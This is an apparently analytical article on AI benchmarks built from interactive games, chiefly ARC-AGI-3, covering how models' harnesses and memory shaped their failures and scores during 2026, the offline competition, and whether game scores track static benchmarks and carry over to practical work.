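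The third failure was winning a level without understanding it. In ka59, which has two characters and two target outlines, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions. It wrongly believed that a click teleported the active character, but the level was simple enough to win anyway. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but Opus 4.7 decided that it had to click each target to fill it, and it never recovered from this mistake.

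A win like this is weak evidence for the player's theory. Let $F$ be the false theory, $T$ the true one and $D$ everything that happened on the first level. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(T \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(D \mid T)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(T)}$$

If both theories predict that the 37 actions will win, the first fraction on the right is 1, so winning doesn't change the odds between them. The CoinRun player's training had the same problem. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so reaching it didn't show whether the coin or the end mattered. To separate the theories, Opus 4.7 needed to try a click for which they predicted different results.

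ARC Prize puts a run of ar25 in the same category, but it fits less well. Opus 4.7 understood the game's mirrored movement by step 4 and deserved its win on the first level. On the second, it discovered at step 227 that it could move the mirror's axis, but it didn't hold on to that correct idea and began imagining rules about punching holes.

### A wrong theory or none

The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 quickly found a rule and acted on it confidently, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but less likely to use it. In ar25, it identified the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59, it correctly listed the two targets and the second character it could switch to, but never settled on a plan.

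ARC Prize describes this as a matter of compression, which means reducing many observations to a short rule. Opus 4.7 compressed its observations into the wrong rule, and GPT-5.5 struggled to compress them at all. Both models scored below half a percent, so the scores alone would not have revealed this difference. A model like Opus 4.7 needs to look for evidence against its theory, while one like GPT-5.5 needs to pick a theory and test it. The contrast is only a tendency, because GPT-5.5 also settled on a wrong theory when it treated ls20 as Breakout.

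The harness may also have caused some of this difference, because the replies it kept from OpenAI's models at the time did not include their reasoning. A model that has to reinterpret the game at every move could easily seem indecisive, while one that can see its earlier reasoning may repeat an early mistake. This explanation is uncertain because ARC Prize studied GPT-5.5 in the special mode, where it described its thinking more explicitly, and does not report how much of this the model could see later.

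### Failures of memory and failures of reasoning

If a model stops making a mistake when only the harness changes, the mistake was not a fixed limit of the model. The failure in cd82 largely went away when Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play the game as a coding agent, with room for about 250,000 tokens of context and the ability to run Python and save notes. GPT-5.5 finished the game consistently with or without their searchable record of every move. The record made little difference. A typical winning run took 213 actions with it and 271 without it.

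That experiment gave the model programming tools as well as a better memory, so it does not show which of them mattered. In its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI changed only the memory, by preserving the model's reasoning and summarising its early moves. OpenAI's example is a six-level game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six. Better memory alone can therefore be enough for a model to learn a game it had seemed unable to understand.

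Memory is a less likely explanation when a model mistakes a new game for an old one, since this can happen in the first few moves. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues that the problem is perception. He gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. The model used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when it received the board as raw numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 when it received an image. It needed only six when it also had a description of the scene and could write Python, compared with about ten for a person.

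Banwait tried each form only once, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but a tenfold difference is hard to ignore. His second experiment is less convincing. On a harder level of ls20, the model ran out of actions when it had only screenshots, but won in six actions when it also had a description of what each object did and how the game worked. Banwait concludes that the model's planning was already good enough. That seems right, but the description included the rules that a player is supposed to discover, so the result does not show that the difficulty was in seeing the board. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol also improved greatly while still receiving the boards as text.

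Better memory does not reliably correct a false theory either, because the agent may store the theory and keep using it. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that won the first level of the game wa30 by treating certain objects as pushable boxes, then failed the second level by doing the same. The agent kept its memory as written summaries, which reduced 2,416 entries to 106. It once guessed from a bar on the screen that its moves were limited, filed the guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as fact from then on.

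Their later agents had a complete log of play and wrote programs to analyse it. Wu and colleagues followed these programs through 689 changes of level, in seven runs with three different models. After a change of level, the agents neither rewrote nor reused 74% of their existing programs. When they rewrote one, they tended to keep the general rules and replace the details. In su15, for example, a simulation of the fifth level had nine functions. The version for the sixth level kept the five that described how the game worked and replaced the four that described the pieces and the winning condition.

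Using its log, the agent eventually corrected beliefs that had never been true. The worst mistakes came from beliefs that were true on one level and false on the next, such as a fixed number that the agent had written into a program. The agent solved this by making the number an input that it had to supply again for each level. It had no similar solution for its written notes, where it added corrections without removing the original claims. Even with a complete memory, the model therefore still has to judge which of its lessons are out of date.

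Several harnesses make the model check its theory of the game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of a coding agent on the public games. One only had to describe the game in text. The most demanding one had to write the game as a program, simplify it repeatedly, and check that it reproduced every past observation exactly. This version scored highest with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort each, although its lead was sometimes small and its cost was much higher. Requiring a program without the checks did not always help, as GPT-5.5 did better with text descriptions.

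With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the text version completed every public level and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A strong enough model can apparently avoid or correct false theories without being told to test them in code, although all four versions had the option to run Python. Rodionov warns that the model came out after the games, so this result may not carry over to hidden games.

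Checking its theory against past observations might not have helped Opus 4.7 in ka59, because a false theory can fit everything that has happened so far. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which the agent attaches a prediction to each batch of actions, so that each batch tests its theory of the game. With this harness, GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the public games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1%. The harness also maintains a model of the game and a memory, so it is unknown how much the predictions alone helped.

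The early failures therefore came partly from the harness and partly from the model's reasoning. Much of the trouble in cd82 went away when the same model had a better harness. Keeping a false theory after a win is more a failure of reasoning, because the model has to re-examine something that has just worked, and memory helps only if the model goes back to the evidence.

### The rise on the hidden games

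The scores below are for the semi-private games, all from plain harnesses that do not preserve private reasoning. Each row gives the leading score at the time, except the second and third, which are the models in the failure study:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Launch harness, original prompt |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Launch harness, original prompt |
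| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Launch harness, original prompt |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Same harness, new prompt inviting notes |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Same harness, new prompt |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Probably the same harness and prompt |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Standard harness |

ARC Prize does not name the harness for Opus 5, but it dates the result to 24 July, before it began reporting scores with providers' own memory features. The jump in score from GPT-5.6 Sol to Opus 5 may be partly due to the disputed difference in interfaces. The Decoder interprets Chollet's later comments as conceding that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

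In March, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok-4.20 all scored close to zero (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). GPT-5.6 Sol was the first frontier model to finish a game in an official test, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The passages he quotes from ARC Prize's analysis describe a different kind of failure from those in May. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always worked out the main mechanics of a game, and its losses came from failures in planning. In lp85, for example, it found that it could park one tile a step to the side so that a loop could move another tile without disturbing the parked one. But when a level needed a longer chain of such steps, it could not combine them into a working plan.

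Alberto concluded that reaching 50% would depend on better scaffolding around the model rather than more intelligence. Three weeks later, OpenAI's experiment partly supported him, since preserving the model's reasoning tripled its score on the public games. But GPT-6 Astra then passed 50% with a plain harness, so a better model could also reach that score without better scaffolding.

Most models still scored poorly. Among those released in October and November, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8%, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small 2.6%, Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.4% and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview 0.2%. In the same weeks, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored above 97% when using their providers' features.

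### Symbolic notes and human efficiency

With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra can carry forward only what it writes down, so its notes partly show how it understood a game. In s5i5, the player extends, retracts and rotates coloured mechanisms by clicking controls. Astra invented a shorthand for these operations. One entry, `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`, records where to click for each operation. Another, `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, lists changes to two mechanisms in the order it planned to make them.

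These notes connect what the controls do to a plan for using them, which Opus 4.7 failed to do in cd82. Opus 5 had written this way before Astra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July that Opus 5 had translated tasks into algebraic notation and written equations for reflections. Opus 5 scored only about half as much as Astra later did, so symbolic notes don't guarantee success. ARC Prize thought Astra's notes were unusually precise and dense.

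Astra also played efficiently. In a run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The typical tester did not reach that baseline. However, the symbolic notes come from Standard runs. With the Provider Adapter, Astra could also draw on its hidden reasoning, and nobody outside OpenAI can see whether that reasoning used the same notation.

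Before the launch, ARC Prize expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. Instead, the best models seem either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person. This suggests that the hard part was discovering the rules. Programs that search by brute force still use far more actions than people.

When ARC Prize gave Astra the PRO-LONG harness, which let it write code, Astra built separate tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened. The later programs extended mechanics covered by the earlier ones, so Astra was both reusing what it had learned and testing it.

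### The offline competition

The contest whose results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026 had different rules from the tests of commercial models. Each entry had to play the hidden games without internet access, using models whose weights anyone can download. It had to run on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory and finish within nine hours. Entrants could build any harness they liked.

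Progress was slow at first. When the organisers awarded a first milestone prize on 30 June, the best entry, The Duck from the research company Tufa Labs, had scored 1.21%, according to Banwait. ARC Prize says The Duck showed a small Qwen model the board as an image and as text, gave it a tool for zooming in on regions, and let it play by writing Python. When the model's context filled up, The Duck dropped the oldest messages. Tufa Labs found that giving the model hand-made tools lowered its score. The third-placed entry, forge, had a component for proposing several actions and choosing between them, but its best run had that component switched off.

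Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the final contest with 72.56% and a competitor called Fields Model came second. The $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. A separate prize for papers had 708 submissions, and Fox and colleagues won it for letting a model use code to search a complete history of play. Scores rose from 1.21% to 72.56% under tight hardware limits, so systems other than a company's largest models can also learn these games.

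*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard shown during the contest. The final ranking depends on a private leaderboard, so this score is not directly comparable with Tufa Labs' 72.56%. Each of Frieder's agents tests ideas about a game with short batches of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs, which remain available when the model's context fills up. Recording rejected ideas should help with the indecision that ARC Prize saw in GPT-5.5, because the agent is less likely to return to them.

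Much of Frieder's work went into making a large model fit on the card. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 176 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which would take up about 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised sub-networks, called experts, and stored the remaining experts at three bits per parameter. At three bits throughout, even the full model would need only about 66 gigabytes. Further training helped the smaller model imitate the original. After six hours of play, one of the selected entries also switched to a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. None of this training used the test games. Frieder concludes in the title that many choices contributed to the score and no single one explains it.

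Banwait's entry, Sarbloh, used the same Qwen model on the same type of card and scored 16.53%. An earlier attempt with an open harness scored at most 0.27% and restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games without winning any. Sarbloh adds a program that analyses each board before passing it to the model. The program presents what it can calculate, such as which areas connect, as fact. It labels each object's purpose as a guess and gives an action that would test it. The guesses need testing because, on 23 games that Banwait did not use in development, they were right between 6% and 50% of the time.

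The comparison with Frieder weakens Banwait's claim that perception is the main obstacle. Careful analysis of the board probably helped Sarbloh, but another system scored much higher with the same base model by other means. Sarbloh's lead over The Duck does not measure the value of better perception either, because The Duck used an older and smaller model.

### What the rise means

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a step change in what frontier models can do, and meaningful progress towards generalisation. It does not consider the result proof of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals. They are deterministic, so a player who confirms a rule once on a level can rely on it there, which is often not true outside such games. The next version of the test, planned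 for early 2027, will look at whether models can come up with new ideas.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, gave a similar verdict in a post titled "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra". In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, the user gleem quotes him as calling the model "pretty impressive" and noting reports that it was a genuine advance. Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated that Astra built them, but he wanted more evidence.

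Marcus and ARC Prize therefore agree that the advance is real and disagree mainly in emphasis. The evidence for Marcus's explanation of the advance is mixed. Astra's notes contain explicit rules and variables, as do the programs that strong agents write for these games. But GPT-5.6 Sol completed all the public levels in Rodionov's study when only a text description was required. And because Astra's reasoning is hidden, it is unclear whether its notation helps it reach its conclusions or mostly records conclusions it reached in some other way.

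The 55 semi-private games have different mechanics, so a model that scores 81.2% on them has coped with a wide range of unfamiliar rules. But Astra's score fell by more than a third when a change of harness made the model rely on its own notes. The tests also leave out random events and goals that change during play, either of which could expose a weakness that these games cannot.

Developers may also have trained their models on games similar to the public ones, which came out months before the best-scoring models. Access to the public games alone cannot explain the rise, because many later models from other companies still scored below 6%, but deliberate training could explain part of it.

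## Whether game scores match static scores and carry over to other work

A game test costs much more to run than a set of questions. If it ranks models in the same order as a static benchmark, evaluators could save money by using only the benchmark. If the order differs, they need to know whether the difference predicts anything outside games, such as how well a model writes software or uses the web.

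### The same models on puzzles and games

ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 allow a fairly close comparison, because both use coloured grids and assume only core knowledge. In the static puzzles, as Chollet and colleagues describe them, a solver has all the evidence from the start and gets two attempts at each answer. In the games, it has to produce the evidence by acting. ARC Prize lists results on both tests for 19 models. Here are ten of them, with plain-harness scores added where they are known:

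| Model | Static puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Games (ARC-AGI-3), as listed | Games, plain harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | Probably 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% | Not known |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% | Not known |
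| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% | Not known |
| Grok 4.7 | 61.4% | 10.1% | Not known |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% | Not known |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Argon and Opus 5 are about two points apart on the puzzles. That gap could be due to chance, because the semi-private set has only 120 puzzles and a score near 92% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. In the games, their scores range from 7.8% to 97.5%.

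Part of that range comes from the harness, which the list of results does not specify. With the plain harness, Argon's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol shrinks from 90 points to 42. Another option is to give GPT-5.6 Sol OpenAI's memory features, two settings that nearly tripled its score on the public games. The same factor on the hidden games would give it about 22%, still 75 points behind Argon. The harness therefore explains between about a sixth and a half of the gap, depending on which harness both models use.

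Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are also two points apart on the puzzles but 70 points apart in the games. The largest known gap between the two harnesses is 48 points, for Argon. Even if Sonnet 5.5 had used its provider's features and would lose 48 points without them, it would still score about 25%, nearly ten times Inkling 2 Small's score.

Static scores depend on the harness too. Chollet and colleagues report that a harness from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

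Despite these gaps, the two tests rank the 19 models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Every model above 93% on the puzzles scored above 96% in the games, and every model below 82% on the puzzles scored about 10% or less in the games. For models between 82% and 93%, the puzzle score barely predicted the game score. The models above 93% were all released in September or later, when ARC Prize had begun using providers' memory features, so the harness may make the agreement look closer than it is.

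A single general ability could produce this pattern if the games were simply harder than the puzzles. In a common model of test scores, a test-taker with ability $\theta$ succeeds on a test of difficulty $b$ with probability $p$, where

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b$$

Subtracting a model's value for the games from its value for the puzzles removes $\theta$ and leaves the difference in difficulty, which should be the same for every model. With the plain harness, it is about 2.4 for both GPT-6 Astra and Argon. Applying that difference to the other models' puzzle scores predicts game scores of about 53% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 58% for Fable 5.2, but they scored 7.8% and 81.2%. This check is rough because the game score measures efficiency rather than the proportion of correct answers, but the prediction errors are much too large to be explained by sampling error.

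Memory is a likely reason for the gap between puzzle and game scores. A model can solve a static puzzle in one stretch of reasoning, so a harness that discards reasoning between moves doesn't affect its puzzle score. Practice is another likely reason, since developers have had years to train models on the puzzle format, whereas the games were new in March 2026. Either could make a model score higher on the puzzles even if it reasons equally well in both.

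### Correlations with other benchmarks

The 2025 version of *lmgame-Bench* ranked eight models on five games and on 20 static benchmarks, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. It left out Super Mario Bros. because scores varied too much between runs. Sokoban rankings agreed most with those for maths and coding, and Candy Crush rankings with those for coding. Tetris and 2048 rankings agreed most with those for collections of puzzles such as Connections, a word game. Rankings on Ace Attorney, a courtroom story game, agreed most with those on a language test.

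The researchers also looked for a few underlying abilities that could account for all the scores. If $M_{ij}$ is model $i$'s result on test $j$, the method finds numbers such that

$$M_{ij} \approx \sum_{k} a_{ik}\, b_{jk}$$

where $a_{ik}$ is how much of ability $k$ the model has and $b_{jk}$ is how much the test depends on it. Four abilities emerged, which the researchers interpret as language and general knowledge, coding, symbolic puzzles, and physical reasoning. Sokoban drew on the last two, and Ace Attorney mainly on the first. On this analysis, games mix abilities that static tests also measure, and no separate ability for interactive play appeared.

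Eight models are too few to establish that. A rank correlation among eight models has to exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. With 100 pairs of game and benchmark, about five would exceed that by chance even if none were related. The static benchmarks also correlate with one another. In the published rankings, a test of general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and a set of maths questions from LiveBench have a rank correlation of 0.90. If scores on a game correlate with maths scores, they will therefore usually correlate with knowledge scores too, and the correlation cannot show which of the two abilities the game requires.

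A further analysis used five kinds of static test to predict how the models ranked in each game. It fitted Sokoban well and 2048 badly, but it used six adjustable numbers for eight models, so a good fit is weak evidence. The weights were also unstable, since maths had a weight of 1.98 in predicting Tetris but almost zero when the researchers replaced the language and physics tests with tests of knowledge and puzzles.

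Other researchers found weaker links. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (2025) tested models on games based on the television series Squid Game. Scores correlated only weakly with three common benchmarks, including 0.37 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. The paper suggests that static and dynamic abilities may be largely separate. But noisy scores also lower a correlation:

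$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Here $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning how well each test's results correlate with those of a repeat. If a game has a reliability of 0.3 and a benchmark 0.9, even a perfect relationship will produce a correlation of only 0.52. Some games are that noisy. In Super Mario Bros., OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 2,126 points over three runs with a standard deviation of 1,778. A low correlation is therefore evidence of a separate ability only if the researchers show that the game gives repeatable scores.

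*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) compared models' game and static scores with their results on tests of specific mental skills. Reasoning results correlated with both kinds of score. Planning results correlated more strongly with static scores. Working memory results correlated with game scores, which fits the importance of memory in ARC-AGI-3. The paper calls this analysis speculative because the skill tests were not designed for language models.

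### Training on games and testing elsewhere

Correlations cannot show whether two tests need the same skill or stronger models are just better at everything. Training gives more direct evidence. If a model practises only a game and then improves at something else, the practice must have changed something that both tasks use, though that may be only a habit of answering in the right format.

In *lmgame-Bench*, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with reinforcement learning on easy versions of Sokoban or Tetris. The Sokoban boards were 6 by 6 cells with one box. These are the success rates in percent:

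| Test | Untrained | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same size | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, larger board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one block type | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Stacking blocks, shown as a 2D table | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Writing database queries (BIRD) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| Shopping on a simulated website (WebShop) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

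Training helped with the other game and with planning, but not with maths or databases. When the researchers trained the model on the maths problems instead, it barely improved at the games. The success rate nearly tripled on WebShop, the closest of these tests to practical work.

A simpler explanation for the WebShop gain is that the required answer format had lowered the model's score, and Sokoban training partly taught it to handle that format. All the tests in the table except the school maths problems required the model to write its thoughts between special markers before answering. Without this requirement, the *untrained* model scored 37.9% on WebShop, twice the trained model's score in the table. The Sokoban-trained models scored 41.8% and 43.8% without the markers, but with 256 test cases, gains of that size could be chance.

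Even the improvement at Sokoban largely disappears, since the untrained model solved 21.1% of the boards without the markers. More of the planning gain remains. On the 2D block-stacking task without markers, the model's score rose from 12.8% to 23.1% after it practised Sokoban while writing out its thoughts, but only to 13.5% after it practised without writing them out. Practising reasoning during play seems to have helped on this task.

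Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, report broader gains. They had models play noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game against copies of themselves, so the opponent improved along with the model. Rewards came only at the end of a game. To allow for advantages such as moving first, the method keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the result for each game $G$ and each side $p$, and learns from the difference:

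$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions, six of them in maths, and compared self-play with imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model:

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
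| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in answering questions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points. The last two, which had already been trained to follow instructions or reason, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. One would expect this pattern if much of the benefit came from learning to work through a problem and state an answer, which the last two could already do.

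The game results are consistent with this. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7% of its games on average, and the self-play model won 59.5%. An instruction-tuned model without the game training won 57.6%. In one dice game, the base model won 0.2% and the instruction-tuned model won 97.6%. The base model's losses there look more like failures to make valid moves than bad tactics.

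Liu and colleagues argue that self-play taught real reasoning, because training against a fixed opponent helped less even though the games and formats were the same. This is a useful control, but at first the model lost every game to the fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. If every result is a loss, the running average approaches the value of a loss, $A_{G,p}$ approaches zero, and the model learns almost nothing, including about format.

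They also used GPT-4.1 to look for reasoning habits in the models' games and maths solutions. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, and calculated expected values in 78% of games and 28% of solutions. A habit that appears in both may have come from the games, but case analysis is also common in mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives clearer evidence that habits can carry over. A model trained only on a teacher's puzzle solutions began to use the teacher's methods, such as proposing a hypothesis and backtracking, on hard maths problems.

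Such habits are useful, but they differ from skill at a game. *Stratagem* (2026) makes the same distinction within a model's reasoning. Listing the options and comparing their expected payoffs would help with many decisions, while "King usually wins, so bet" helps only in poker.

### Longer answers and better controls

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images, on the arcade game Snake. Each training example was a single position, not a whole game, and the model had to name the best and worst moves. Its average score across three groups of visual tests rose from 49.1% to 62.3%. Most of the gain came from CLEVR+, which tests arithmetic about pictures of 3D objects, where the score rose from 54.9% to 82.6%. Geometry scores rose by ten points and maths scores by less than two.

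The study includes a good control for the effect of practising the answer format. The researchers repeated the training with random moves marked as correct. The model still had to answer in the same format, but the average rose only to 49.4%, so practising the format was not enough to produce the full gain.

Longer answers are harder to rule out as the cause of the higher scores. Each change to the training that raised the scores also made the model write more before answering, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign of better reasoning. But a model may score higher just because it writes more, and it could learn to do that from almost any task. Researchers could test this by giving the trained and untrained models the same number of tokens to reason with. If the gap between their scores closed, the improvement would have come from longer reasoning rather than better reasoning.

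Several groups had trained the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on maths or other reasoning problems instead of games. Most of their models scored between 76% and 83% on CLEVR+, about the same as after training on Snake, so most of the gain on CLEVR+, which was the largest, did not require games.

Xie and colleagues also report that their model, after training on Snake and a second game about rotating objects, beat a maths-trained model called MM-Eureka by 28.7 points on geometry. The whole lead comes from one of two tests, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8%. The model MM-Eureka was trained from scored 45.6% on that test, so a problem with MM-Eureka's answer format probably caused the low score. MM-Eureka scored two points higher than Xie and colleagues' model on the other test.

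Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) designed a newer experiment, reported in *GlyphBench*, to include this comparison. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games and puzzles, over about 100,000 episodes, and tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems, alongside versions trained on maths and on code. The game-trained model scored 63.48%, higher than the maths-trained, code-trained and untrained models. General practice at reasoning should have helped all three trained models, so this is better evidence that games teach something extra. However, Reasoning Gym includes logic puzzles and games of its own, which gives game training an advantage over maths training.

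The evidence for transfer is good for planning and puzzles, mixed for maths and weak for practical tasks. All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. A frontier model may have less to learn from simple games because it has already had extensive training in reasoning, like the two models that gained least in *SPIRAL*.

### Predicting practical work

A model can be much better at other work than its game score suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the hidden games, but OpenAI says the model has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Alberto called the game score scandalous but described the latest models, including this one, as fantastic at code and agentic tasks.

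Part of the explanation is the official harness, which gave the model a much worse memory than it has in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. A game score from this kind of harness can hardly predict how a model will do at work. For an independent test of software skills by the research organisation METR, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up the Codex harness. METR (2026) warned that its result depended heavily on its own judgements in analysing the runs, so measures of practical work have problems too.

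A model that scores high on one set of games can also do poorly on others. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, but its best NetHack run reached a progression of only 20.6%. Creus Castanyer and colleagues ran it once on Craftax, a survival game with nine floors to explore, and it got 51.4% of the possible reward with a harness that supplied guidance for each floor. In *ExeWorldBench*, where it wrote code for 3D worlds, it did far worse on long chains of events than on short ones. If near-perfect results on one set of games do not carry over to other games, they are unlikely to carry over reliably to office work.

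Even within one game, a model's score depends on how the harness displays the game. In Craftax, GPT-5.6 Sol got 11.4% of the possible reward with the map shown as a grid of text symbols, 3.7% with images and 0.3% with the game's original text.

There are still good reasons to expect some connection. A programming agent edits code, runs the tests and uses the results to decide what to do next, the same loop as in a game. An agent on an unfamiliar website has to find out what the buttons do, remember which pages it has tried and recover from wrong turns. In 2026, methods also moved successfully from work to games, such as the memory features of OpenAI's products and NVIDIA's AVO agent. These cases show that work and games both need good management of memory and tools, but not that the model that is better at games will also be better at work.

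Games differ greatly from work. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps language and outside knowledge out of its games, while much practical work depends on both. For example, a lawyer's assistant has to know the law, and a programmer has to understand what a vague request probably means.

Feedback is also much better in games. An ARC-AGI-3 game responds immediately to every action and reports without error when the player has finished a level. Programming with good automatic tests provides similar feedback, so game scores may predict performance there better than in work such as writing a strategy or advising a client, where the first clear sign of a mistake may come months later.

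A player can also restart a level after a mistake, which only uses some extra actions, whereas an agent that sends a private document to the wrong person cannot take it back. Games that reward bold exploration could therefore favour a model that is too reckless for practical use. Robots face further difficulties: objects slip, sensor readings are imperfect, and the world keeps moving while the model computes its next action. ARC-AGI-3 includes none of these difficulties, and none of the training experiments above tested a robot.

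To be worth its cost, a game test would have to predict work better than static tests already do. Let $r_{GW}$ be the correlation between game scores and work, $r_{GS}$ between game and static scores, and $r_{WS}$ between work and static scores. The partial correlation measures what is left of the link between games and work among models with equal static scores:

$$r_{GW\cdot S} = \frac{r_{GW} - r_{GS}\,r_{WS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GS}^2)(1-r_{WS}^2)}}$$

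In ARC Prize's results, the correlation between game and static scores, $r_{GS}$, is 0.89. If static scores had a correlation of 0.9 with work, game scores would need one above 0.80 to add anything. A correlation of 0.75 between game scores and software work, though high, could therefore give evaluators no reason to run the games. The best way to look for added value is to compare models like Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, which static puzzles hardly separate. If Sonnet 5.5 were much better at practical tasks as well as at games, the game scores would reflect a difference that the puzzle scores don't.

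### Training for the games

Any such link can weaken once developers start to train for the games. Suppose work performance depends on general ability and on unrelated factors that vary equally between models. Suppose a game score depends on the same general ability and on special training, which varies $t$ times as much as ability does. If these influences are independent, the correlation between games and work is

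$$r_{GW} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1+t)}}$$

With no special training, this is 0.71. If special training varies three times as much as ability, it falls to 0.35 for the same game, because the scores then mostly reflect differences in special training.

In one small comparison, Snake and MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, ranked two models in opposite orders. After training on Snake and the rotation game, Xie and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o in eight of ten games of Snake, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight of ten as well. On MMMU, it scored 58.0%, while GPT-4o scored 69.1%.

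Written advice can have the same effect without any training. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes manuals for the games and another reads them. Gemini 3.7 Flash, using manuals written by GPT-5.6, scored 96.42% on the public games. The manuals cover particular games, so they would help little in a new game and not at all with office work.

How much harm special training does depends on how well it transfers. If practice on thousands of invented games made a model generally better at exploring and planning, its higher game score would partly reflect a real improvement, and its other work should improve too. *GlyphBench* offers some support for this, but in *lmgame-Bench*, a fivefold increase in success at Tetris came with no improvement in maths and a drop in database work. An evaluator could check by testing a model on new games and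 practical tasks before and after game training. If only the game scores rose, they would have become a worse guide to how well the model does other work.
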